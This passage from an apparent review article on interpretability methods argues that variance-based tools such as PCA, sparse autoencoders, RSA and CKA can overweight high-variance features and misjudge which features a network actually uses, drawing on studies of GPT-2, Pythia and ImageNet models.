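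For the importance of a feature, they used

importance = average of |w × z|,

where w is the change in the output for the predicted class when the feature increases by one unit. The measure therefore includes the feature's own magnitude as well as the network's sensitivity to it. In the two-unit network with activations (3a, b), for example, both features would have an importance of 1, so the measure can detect a low-variance feature that a large weight compensates for. But a low score may mean that the weight is small, that the feature's values are small or that the feature is rare. Fel and colleagues point out that, given equal weights, more frequent features score higher.

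The greater reliance on simple features mentioned earlier means that complex features were generally less important by this measure at the end of training. More complex features also tended to become decodable later in training (a correlation of nearly 0.5).

Part of the link between complexity and importance may come from the formulas, because both depend on a feature's magnitude. Suppose probes recover two features equally well, with an average R² of 0.8, but the second feature's values are half as large, so its variance is 0.25 instead of 1. Their complexity scores are then 0.2 and 0.8, and if they have the same output weight, the second has half the importance. It would look more complex and less important, although it is no harder to recover. Fel and colleagues say that feature variances are typically around 1 or less, and the more equal they are, the smaller this effect. Using the same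 formulas, they found no such link after the first epoch (one pass through the training images), which suggests that the formulas are not the whole explanation, unless the variances were more equal at that stage.

If the trend is real, it is in tension with the controlled experiments. The two-question network had to use its hard feature as much as its easy one, because half of its answers depended on the hard one. An ImageNet network doesn't have to use whiskers as much as grass, and simple features may be enough to classify many images. So in natural training, simpler features may tend to have more variance and matter more to the network, and a feature's variance may be a reasonable guide to its use on average. The controlled experiments show that a feature's variance can differ from how much the network uses it, but not how often this happens.

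Complex features can matter a great deal as a group even if each one matters little. Performance fell noticeably when Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features, which they call "support features". The complex features were also less redundant, in that masking some of the layer's units removed more of the information about them. This resembles the sparser representation of hard features in the two-question network.

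The ImageNet study cannot show why a given complex feature has low importance. The feature may be useful for only a few classes, or simpler features may provide the same information, or training may have amplified it less. A closer parallel to the two-question experiment would compare simple and complex features of equal importance to test whether the complex ones explain less variance. Even that comparison would include only features in the dictionary. Because Fel and colleagues fitted the dictionary by minimising squared error, it could lack a feature with very little variance.

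### Keeping the high-variance directions in GPT-2

In language models, researchers have mostly studied directions instead of individual features. A transformer consists of *blocks*, each of which adds its output to a running vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 it has 768 dimensions, and Salfati found that two directions held 90% of its variance after block 3. The eight-direction result mentioned earlier comes from a series of tests in which Salfati kept different numbers of the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8.

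| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Removing the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati explains this with the earlier formula, in which importance is variance times sensitivity. The output was about equally sensitive to a little noise added along any direction, and Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard.

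That conclusion does not follow, because if sensitivity is the same in every direction, importance is exactly as concentrated as variance. The top eight directions should then have about 95% of the importance. They average 11.9% of the variance each, while the other 760 average 0.0066%. For all the directions to be equally important, sensitivity would have to be about 1,800 times higher in the low-variance ones. Sensitivity would have to be 19 times higher there even for the two groups to have equal total importance.

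The noise test also measures the response to a small change along one direction, whereas the projection deletes hundreds of directions at once, in several blocks. In a separate experiment, Salfati found that errors accumulate when several consecutive blocks are replaced with linear approximations, partly because each replacement changes the next block's inputs.

Salfati also reports that in Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the 128 highest-variance directions overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best predict the last block's output. If overlap means the average squared cosine between the two sets, two random sets of this size would overlap by 128/4,096, or 3.1%, so high variance was hardly better than chance for identifying the predictive directions.

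But the predictive directions came from *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds the strongest correlations between two sets of variables, regardless of how much each direction varies. Salfati fitted it on only 8,192 tokens, with 4,096 dimensions on each side. At that sample size, CCA can find strong correlations in pure noise unless a penalty is applied. Salfati used one, but the exact overlap may depend on the penalty's strength. A direction's correlation with the last block also does not establish that the model uses it.

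### Massive activations

A few extreme values account for most of the variance in many language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these *massive activations* occur in only two dimensions, on the first token of a text and on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text's content. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they stay largely constant through most of the middle layers and can also occur on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

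Sun and colleagues found that massive activations work like constant terms in a layer's calculations and make attention heads attend to the tokens that carry them. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to look up still has to attend to something. A token with massive activations can serve as a harmless default target, known as an *attention sink*.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first principal component's share of the variance throughout Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model.

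| Position in the network | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings (the input vectors) | 5% |
| Layer 0 | 10% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layers 3 to 7 | 91 to 93% |
| Layer 8 | 87% |
| Layer 9 | 78% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 | 64% |
| After the final normalization | 6% |

In untrained copies of the network, the share was about 4 to 5% in every layer, so training creates the dominant component. This component has almost disappeared by the final normalization, which rescales each token's vector just before the network reads out its prediction. PCA would therefore find one dominant direction in a middle layer but not at the readout.

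The size of this component has little to do with how hard the feature is to compute. Whether a token is the first in its text is easy to compute, but so are many other properties that explain almost no variance. The feature is also uncommon, since only one token per text has it. In GPT-2, the first component explained 97% of the variance across all tokens, but when Delisle and Tan repeated the PCA without the first position, the largest component explained only 4%.

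Under the formula for a binary feature, p(1 − p)‖d‖², a few tokens can dominate the variance if they lie far enough from the rest. If one token in 100 is the first in its passage, p(1 − p) is about 0.01. The difference between first and later tokens can then explain 97% of the variance only if the distance between them is more than 50 times the typical spread that remains. The share also depends on passage length, because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer passages. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the first component explained 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens and 33% with passages of 2,049.

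These measurements suggest a better explanation for Salfati's result, since that analysis does not mention excluding the first position. If the largest component holds only about 4% of the variance at later positions in GPT-2, any eight directions can hold at most 31% of it. Eight directions that keep 95% of the total variance would then preserve the contrast between the first token and the rest, but lose over two-thirds of the variation among later tokens, where the model makes nearly all its predictions. Even if the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the variation that matters for those predictions would be spread over many of them. Salfati's conclusion could therefore be right for ordinary tokens, although the total variance does not support it. Repeating the projection with directions chosen only from later positions would test this.

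#### What happens without the dominant component

Massive activations have some use. Delisle and Tan replaced the first component's value with its average over all tokens. In a second test, they used a separate average for each position in the text. Their results, converted here to perplexity, differ widely between models.

| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average for each position |
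|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51 | 113 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 100 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 4,642 | 85 |

GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B need this component to have the right value at each position, but hardly need the rest of its variation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, restoring the average for each position repaired only part of the damage. Qwen's first component also held 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, which suggests that massive activations also appear on other tokens.

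Although the dominant component can account for nearly all the variance and be essential to the model, it carries almost no information about a text's content. Delisle and Tan trained probes to classify texts by sentiment, news topic and emotion. Across eight models, removing the component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Probes that could read only this component were 38 to 40% accurate, which is close to chance.

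Vision transformers can have the same problem. In DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, the first component explained 96% of the variance across image patches. Adding "register" tokens, which can hold the extreme values in place of the patches, reduced this to about 4%.

### Removing low-variance directions from larger models

If low-variance directions were as important as high-variance ones, a compression method that discards them should do great damage. *SliceGPT* (2024) introduced such a method, which applies PCA layer by layer and deletes the lowest-variance directions. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, tested it on more recent models, with these effects on perplexity:

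| Model | Nothing removed | 10% of directions removed | 25% removed | 35% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.8 | 12.7 | 19.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.7 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 26.4 |

The damage is much milder than in the GPT-2 experiment, which removed far more directions, but removing a quarter of the directions still more than doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B. These figures can't show how closely a direction's variance matches the model's use of it, because there is no comparison that removes equally many random or high-variance directions. They probably also overstate how well the method works, because Moriello and colleagues chose the directions and tested the models on text from the same collection. *SLEB* (2024) reports that the method can do poorly when the text used to choose directions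 differs in kind from the test text, much as the simplified bracket models failed on unfamiliar patterns.

Variance was also an unreliable guide to how much to remove from each layer, evidently because losing the same fraction of variance does not harm every layer equally. *SliceGPT* compared deleting the same fraction of directions from every layer with deleting the same fraction of variance from every layer. The variance-based version improved perplexity slightly in all four OPT models but worsened it in all three Llama-2 models. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose by 0.79 even though this version removed slightly less overall.

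Guda (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, intervening on ten instruction-tuned models with up to 120 billion parameters. Guda compared activations across prompts rather than across all the tokens in a text, so the difference between first and later tokens should not dominate the variance. After setting aside the direction that corresponds to the predicted token, Guda divided the residual stream into the few directions along which activations varied most across prompts, the next few, and the remaining thousands.

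Scrambling the low-variance remainder in an early layer changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as any intervention on the two smaller groups. The effect is this large because the remainder has thousands of dimensions. Halving the activations in those dimensions changed the probabilities about as much as completely randomising the four or so highest-variance dimensions. The two disturbances differ in size, but they suggest that a typical high-variance direction matters more than a typical low-variance one, even though the low-variance directions matter more in total. This is consistent with the ImageNet network, where complex features mattered little individually but considerably as a group.

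The immediate effect of an intervention can understate how much a model uses a direction. Guda rotated the activations in the highest-variance directions by about 100 degrees. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design (in which each token passes through only part of the network), later layers returned the activations to within two degrees of their original orientation. When the disruption continued throughout text generation, the output changed immediately, and the model often began treating the prompt as a different kind of task. Disrupting the next group of directions affected the text only several tokens later.

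### Features with known content

A direction's variance also doesn't tell us what the model uses it for. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing principal components from LLaMA-7B-Chat as it answered reasoning questions. Removing the first mainly changed the format of the answer, while removing the second and third affected how the model drew its conclusions. Removing the fourth through tenth had little effect. The evidence is mostly individual examples, but in them variance roughly separates influential components from unimportant ones without ranking them by their role in the reasoning.

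The variance explained by a feature with known content can depend heavily on the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines directions that probes use to tell true statements from false ones. In layer 25 of a language model, the truth direction explained from 0.5% to 29% of the variance across eight tasks. In six of those tasks, a single orthogonal direction explained more.

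This range has several possible causes. The model may shift its activations less for truth in some tasks, or the prompts may differ more in other ways, which raises the total variance and lowers truth's share. The model may also rely on truth less when a task does not call for it. In the two-question network, the researchers could rule out this last explanation because they had fixed the role of each feature. In a pretrained model, they would have to intervene on the truth direction in every task and compare how much the answers change.

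## Sparse autoencoders and scores based on reconstruction

Squared error decided which directions went into the ImageNet dictionary and the GPT-2 projections. It also shapes what a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns. An SAE, one of the main tools for finding individual features in language models, is a small network that reconstructs another network's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. PCA finds at most as many directions as a layer has units, all at right angles. An SAE has neither restriction, which matters if a layer represents more features than it has units.

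### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector h into an approximation ĥ in three steps:

1. The *encoder* computes many weighted sums of h, adds a constant to each and sets the negative ones to zero.
2. The result is the *sparse code* z, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero.
3. The *decoder* multiplies each entry of z by its own direction and adds everything up, so that ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. The directions d₁ to dₘ are the *dictionary*, and b is a constant vector.

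Dan Braun (not the Braun of the linear-network theorems), Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In these SAEs, h had 768 entries and z had 46,080. In the three SAEs they examined most closely, only about 30 to 70 entries of z were active on a typical token.

Training minimises the average of

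‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the *sparsity penalty*, whose strength is λ. The dictionary directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making z smaller and the directions longer. A common variant, *TopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. In both versions, the loss depends only on the activations, not on what the network does with them afterwards.

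### How squared error favours high-variance features

Suppose the dictionary has no entry for a binary feature that is present with probability p and shifts the activations by d. At best, the SAE reconstructs the average of the two cases, which leaves a squared error of p(1 − p)‖d‖², equal to the variance that the feature explains. If the features are independent, the errors from missing features add up, so giving a feature its own entry lowers the reconstruction error by that feature's variance.

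The sparsity penalty then sets a cutoff for how far a feature must shift the activations to be kept. For a feature present in half of the inputs, the loss is lowest when its entry has the value ‖d‖ − λ, or zero if λ is larger than ‖d‖. In the made-up layer from the first section, A shifts the activations by 6.3 and B by 2. With any λ between 2 and 6.3, the best dictionary keeps A and drops B, though the network depends on both. Rarity doesn't raise the cutoff, because a rare feature also incurs the penalty rarely. But when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, rare features are more likely to be left out, because their entries reduce the total error only slightly.

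A toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows how abrupt this can be. A small network learned to pass 32 features through 8 units, with the squared error weighted so that each feature counted 10% less than the one before. The network represented 22 features well and entirely dropped the other 10, whose weights were below about a tenth of the largest. The network was not an SAE, but weighting a feature's squared error has much the same effect as changing its variance.

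### A dictionary that explains 95% of the variance and loses an answer

In the two-question network, the easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the hard one explains 5%. A dictionary that reproduces everything in the layer except the hard feature therefore explains 95% of the variance. But if the reconstruction replaces the activations, the hard output no longer varies with parity, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

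A second score does detect the damage. Researchers put the reconstruction back into the network, measure how much the loss rises, and compare this with the rise from a cruder replacement, such as the average activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction) / (rise in loss with the average).

In the example, the original loss is close to zero. An output that receives only the average assigns a probability of ½ to each answer, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Losing one answer therefore increases the loss by half as much as losing both.

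| What the dictionary misses | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hard feature | 95% | 50% |
| Only the easy feature | 50% | 50% |
| Only the variance unrelated to either | 55% | 100% |

The first dictionary explains the most variance of the three, but it is worse for the network than the third, which leaves nine times as much variance unexplained.

### The 2024 prediction

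Lampinen and colleagues predicted in 2024 that SAEs would favour high-variance features for this reason, and might neglect others that the network uses in its computations. They did not train an SAE to test this, and there appears to be no published direct test as of December 2026. A test would take little compute. Researchers could train dictionaries of different sizes on the two-question network and record the size at which an entry for parity first appears. They could then stretch the activations along the hard feature's direction until the two features' variances match, and repeat the training.

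The closest evidence comes from training SAEs on whitened activations, which have the same variance in every direction. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made it easier to predict concepts from a few SAE entries, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. This result fits the prediction if some useful features have low variance, but whitening may also help for other reasons.

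A direct test would also have to separate the effect of variance from that of the sparsity penalty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that the penalty alone favours simple cues. Text in which a model reasons often contains a recurring word such as "wait". One entry can capture that word with little penalty, while the more varied activity that accompanies reasoning needs many small entries, each of which adds to the penalty. An autoencoder could therefore fail to capture a feature spread over many directions, even if the feature's total variance were high.

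There is direct evidence, however, of the opposite error, in which a dictionary accurately reproduces something the network hardly uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues studied the first principal component in layer 10 of GPT-2. At every position after the first, they replaced its value with one from another text. This changed the model's predictions less than doing the same to any other component in the top 30. Their standard SAE still reproduced the component accurately. It also had a cluster of 593 entries pointing partly away from that direction, compared with 2 in an SAE trained partly on the model's outputs.

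### How far the two scores disagree

Variance explained would still be a good score if errors of the same size usually increased the loss by the same amount. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding random disturbances to language models' activations. The size of a disturbance was only weakly correlated with the change in the loss, and the effect could vary up to a thousandfold depending on the disturbance's direction. The slope of the loss along the disturbance generally predicted the change much better, especially for small disturbances and in later layers.

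A high explained variance therefore doesn't show that an SAE preserves most of the information in the activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) infers this from an explained variance of 0.9978, but the score doesn't show whether the missing 0.22% of the variance matters. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a transformer trained on disease histories, reports both the unexplained variance and the change in the model's predictions, so readers can compare them.

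Neither score shows that the dictionary contains the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a synthetic test with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active entries but only 23.4% with 50, even though extra active entries make reconstruction easier.

### Training on outputs or gradients

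One response is to change the SAE's training objective. In *end-to-end* training, Braun, Taylor and colleagues put the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and replace the reconstruction error with the *KL divergence* between the new and original predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. In the example with two outputs, omitting either feature now adds 0.69 to the loss and omitting the unrelated variance adds nothing, so a dictionary with two entries would be enough. Rare features still count for less, because the loss averages the KL divergence over inputs.

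They compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 that did roughly the same damage to its predictions:

| What the SAE learned to match | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A rise of 0.145 in cross-entropy loss increases perplexity by about 16%. With equal numbers of active entries, both end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably narrow the gap, so it was evidently using entries for things that have little effect on the output. For example, it had separate entries for "by" after "killed", "directed" and "posted", where an end-to-end SAE had broader ones.

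In the same experiment, the SAE trained only on outputs produced vectors that were, at positions after the first, 31% as long as the originals on average, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. Its squared error was much higher than the standard SAE's, but both SAEs raised the loss by the same amount. GPT-2 normalises the length of these vectors before using them, so much of the shrinkage makes no difference.

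End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The SAEs trained only on outputs learned different features from different random starting weights, and their reconstructions led to unusual activations in later layers. These SAEs may have reproduced the right predictions through computations the model doesn't normally use, which is the same problem that Liu and Chen found with interventions. Training the SAEs to match later layers' activations as well made the features much more consistent between runs, and in automated tests these features were at least as easy to interpret as the standard ones. But this adds squared errors back into the loss, which restores some of the weighting by variance.

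Adding the KL divergence only at the end of training may be enough. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the usual way and added it for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50%, and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. It did worse at the sparsest setting, with 20 active entries. A small correction in only two dimensions achieved more than half of the improvement. Much of the rise in loss from standard training may therefore come from errors in a few directions that squared error underweights, though Karvonen did not measure the variance of those directions.

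The fine-tuned SAEs did better on some tests of interpretability and worse on others. One of the tests on which they did worse, Spurious Correlation Removal, is probably unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard test suite and recommends against using that test. Even the most reliable test distinguished poorly between variants of the same kind of SAE.

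Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction error but changed how a TopK SAE chooses its active entries, favouring those that are both large and aligned with a steep slope of the loss. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the reconstructions damaged the predictions slightly less, and 34% of the entries were permanently inactive instead of 43%. When the researchers pushed activations along an entry's direction, the words associated with that entry gained over five times as much probability on average as with an ordinary TopK SAE, mostly because fewer entries had no effect. The drawback is that the SAE needs gradients from the model as well as activations.

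These results support the general criticism of squared error, since SAEs do less damage when their training takes the output into account. They do not show that the features a standard SAE misses are the hard ones.

### Massive activations inflate the score

The massive activations described in the last section make variance explained even less informative. If the first principal component holds a share w of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

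unexplained share outside the component ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

Delisle and Tan found that this approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models they measured. When w is 97%, as in GPT-2, the share of variance missed outside the component is about 33 times the share missed overall. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, which carries nearly all the information about a text's content.

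The size of the problem depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Among publicly released SAEs, the typical error outside the first component was 99 times the overall error for Qwen Scope, 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2, and 1.02 to 1.05 times for three other collections. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations during training, and when Delisle and Tan approximated that filter, Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03.

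Scores based on interventions were misleading too. Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's entries by how much the loss rose when they set an entry to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries had no counterpart in an SAE trained from different random weights, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. Many combinations of entries can add up to the first component, and each training run produced a different one. The parts of these entries that point in other directions cancel out, so deleting one entry leaves some of those parts uncancelled and makes the model's predictions worse. The entry's importance comes from how the SAE divided up the component, so it is weak evidence of which features the model uses.

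Their remedy is to subtract the first component, train the SAE on what remains, and then add the component back. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 entries that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs also did up to 44% less damage to the model. Whitening gave a similar benefit in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it cut the error outside the first component by 39%. But it made the overall error 2.4 times as large, so anyone choosing by total variance explained would have rejected it.

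### Fifteen features, 31% of the variance

Even without massive activations, a percentage of variance is hard to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a letter to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on layer 9 activations at the last word, and selected fifteen entries that responded much more strongly when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one.

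The whole dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance, and the fifteen entries explained 30.7%. Munigety concludes that the interpreted features capture a minority of what the activation encodes. This is correct as a statement about variance, and it is a useful warning against describing the activation as simply "representing Mary".

Removing all fifteen entries reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only about 10%, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. The 31% figure therefore doesn't establish how much the entries contribute to the model's answers, and neither does the removal result, since other parts of the network can carry the same information.

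The other 69% of the variance may still be related to the task. Munigety built every prompt from 16 names, 7 places, 7 objects and two word orders, so all the variance must come from these. Some of the 69% may be information about names that the selection missed. When Munigety tried names that the SAE had not seen in training, three entries outside the ten most selective responded most strongly.

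The SAE was trained on 2,000 prompts of this one type, so the 99.7% figure applies only to prompts like them. The missing 0.3% could also matter, as the last 0.1% did in Salfati's experiment.

### PCA, dictionaries and supervised methods compared

SAEs share PCA's variance weighting, so they would not necessarily do much better than PCA if that were its main weakness. On benchmarks where each method must find something the model demonstrably uses, SAEs have shown no consistent advantage. *MIB* (2025) tests whether a method can isolate a variable in a model's computation and change the model's answer by editing it. The best results came from a method that learns its directions with supervision, from a description of the computation. Under the same selection procedure, principal components and SAE entries generally did no better than single units. PCA did very badly on a multiple-choice task.

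*From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns directions without using labels. It divides the activations into regions and finds a few directions in each. On a part of the same benchmark that tests facts about entities, this method beat PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 points.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 SAEs trained on an image model with simpler methods, by how much of a known effect each could recover. Subtracting the average activations of two conditions recovered 64.3%, more than 13 of the 15 SAEs. PCA recovered between 68.1% and 73.4%, and only one SAE, at 74.7%, beat PCA with the same number of active directions. The SAEs' reconstruction scores did not predict which ones would recover more of the effect. The activations came from pairs of inputs that differed in the signal under study, which may have given that signal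 a high variance and helped PCA. A benchmark could check this by grouping its targets by their share of the variance and comparing the methods within each group.

Steering experiments, in which researchers edit activations to change what a model writes, show similar results. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a test of controlling a model's output language, a difference between averages scored 84.5 and an SAE-based version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A method that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well, as *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) points out, so steering needs its own test.

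*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. Methods that combined several directions with a suitable starting point steered more reliably than those that used directions alone. PCA had such a starting point, the concept's average activation, while the SAE method started from zero. Most of the advantage came from the starting point rather than the choice of directions, and no method consistently beat prompting the model.

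## Comparing networks with one another and with brains

The units of two networks rarely correspond one to one, and no unit of a network corresponds to a particular neuron in a brain. Researchers therefore usually compare such systems by how each one arranges the same set of inputs. The common methods give more weight to features with more variance, so two systems that share one high-variance feature can score as nearly identical even if their other features differ.

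### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) has three steps:

1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record their activations.
2. Within each system, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate one system's list of distances with the other's.

The two lists have the same length no matter how many units each system has, so RSA can compare a small network with a brain scan.

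The two-unit network from the theory section, with activations (3a, b), outputs both a and b. This table compares it with two one-unit networks, one whose unit holds a and one whose unit holds b. It gives the squared distances between pairs of inputs in each network. In a large random sample, about a quarter of all pairs fall into each row.

| How the two inputs differ | Network with (3a, b) | Network with only a | Network with only b |
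|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only in b | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only in a | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| In both | 40 | 4 | 4 |

The first network outputs b just as well as a, but its distances correlate at 0.994 with those of the network that computes only a and at 0.110 with those of the network that computes only b. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the first network hardly computes b.

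### Centred kernel alignment

A close relative of RSA, *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), measures how strongly the units of one system vary together with those of the other. Let X and Y hold the two systems' activations, with one row per input and each unit's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars again denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a system's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

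For the network with (3a, b) and the network with only a, we divide each matrix product by the number of inputs. XᵀX then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06. YᵀY is 1, and XᵀY has the entries 3 and 0, so the CKA is 9/9.06, or 0.994. For the network with (3a, b) and the network with only b, the CKA is 1/9.06, or 0.110. These match the RSA scores.

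The formula squares the variances, which exaggerates the difference between strong and weak features. Here b has 10% of the variance but contributes only 1 of the 82 under the square root.

The network with activations (3a, b) and the rescaled network with activations (a, 3b) produce exactly the same outputs, but the same calculation gives them a CKA of only 18/82, or 0.22. This agrees with the theorems of Braun and colleagues, which imply that RSA reliably tracks function only when some constraint beyond the task fixes the distances between inputs.

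*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which two representations are similar if they agree on the task of reconstructing the whole input. Representations that are similar in this sense must also agree on every simpler task derived from the input. A high CKA doesn't guarantee this, since a network that represents only *a* scores 0.994 but contains no information about *b*.

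### Trained networks that look alike or different

Hermann and Lampinen first observed this problem in trained networks, in the 2020 experiments mentioned earlier. Their MLPs received 32 bits, half of which determined an easy linear feature and the other half an XOR feature. Some networks learned a single label that depended on these features, while others learned to report both. Hermann and Lampinen compared the networks' last hidden layers with RSA and found that two-feature networks resembled easy-only networks, and that networks relying on the easy feature were more consistent with one another.

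The labels could explain part of the difference in consistency, because they always matched the easy feature in this comparison but matched the hard feature only 90% of the time. But the image experiments showed a similar pattern. Pairs of networks trained to recognise shapes had an average similarity of 0.62, while pairs trained on textures, a harder task, reached only 0.41. Pairs of untrained networks also scored 0.62. A network trained on one property resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different property.

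In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained five MLPs for each of many pairs of features that fully determined the labels, then compared all the networks using RSA. Two networks that both computed a pair of parities looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only linear features. If RSA tracked function, networks trained on the same two features would have looked most alike, followed by those with one feature in common.

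The 2025 paper shows the problem in two comparisons. In the first, networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. As in the CKA example, this happens because the easy feature dominates the variance. In the second, networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier features of the same input bits. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the different ways a network can encode a nonlinear feature.

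The two hand-built XOR networks described earlier make the second result easier to understand. Network 1 has an OR unit and an AND unit, and network 2 has units for "only X" and "only Y". We can compare them with a third network that copies X and Y into two units.

| Networks compared | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Network 1 and network 2, which both compute XOR | 0.20 |
| Network 1 and the copying network | 0.63 |
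| Network 2 and the copying network | 0.63 |

Each XOR network retains a different part of the information about X and Y, while the copying network retains both parts. The copying network therefore resembles each XOR network more than the XOR networks resemble each other, although a linear readout cannot compute XOR from it. Trained networks are less extreme. Hermann and Lampinen point out that a large hidden layer will probably contain some units of each kind, which would explain why trained XOR networks still have positive similarities.

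### Other measures of similarity

The results hold across several versions of RSA. Hermann and Lampinen mainly used correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activity across units, and found similar results with Euclidean distance and CKA. The 2024 experiments gave similar results with Euclidean and cosine distance. Both teams also tried Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, and Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks.

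Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two activation vectors, but a strong feature still affects that angle more than a weak one does. In the network with (3a, b), changing b turns the vector by 37 degrees, and changing a turns it by 143 degrees. Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, reduces the bias but does not remove it. The scores in the example become 0.89 for the network with only a and 0.45 for the one with only b.

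A stricter measure, *soft matching distance*, is based on matching individual units. Lampinen and colleagues argue that it has a similar weakness because it still relies on correlations between units, which strong features dominate.

Giving every direction equal weight would mainly amplify noise, which can greatly change a similarity score. Suppose two networks have 64 units each, and in both, the same easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the same hard feature explains 5%. The remaining 45% is spread evenly over 62 directions and is unrelated between the networks. Their linear CKA is 0.99. Rescaling every direction to the same variance lowers it to 2/64, or 0.03, because 62 of the 64 directions have nothing in common. The equalised score no longer gives the easy feature more weight than the hard one, but it mostly reflects activity that affects neither answer.

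Researchers could instead weight each direction in an artificial network by its effect on the output. They can rarely do this for a brain, because they seldom know which directions later brain areas use.

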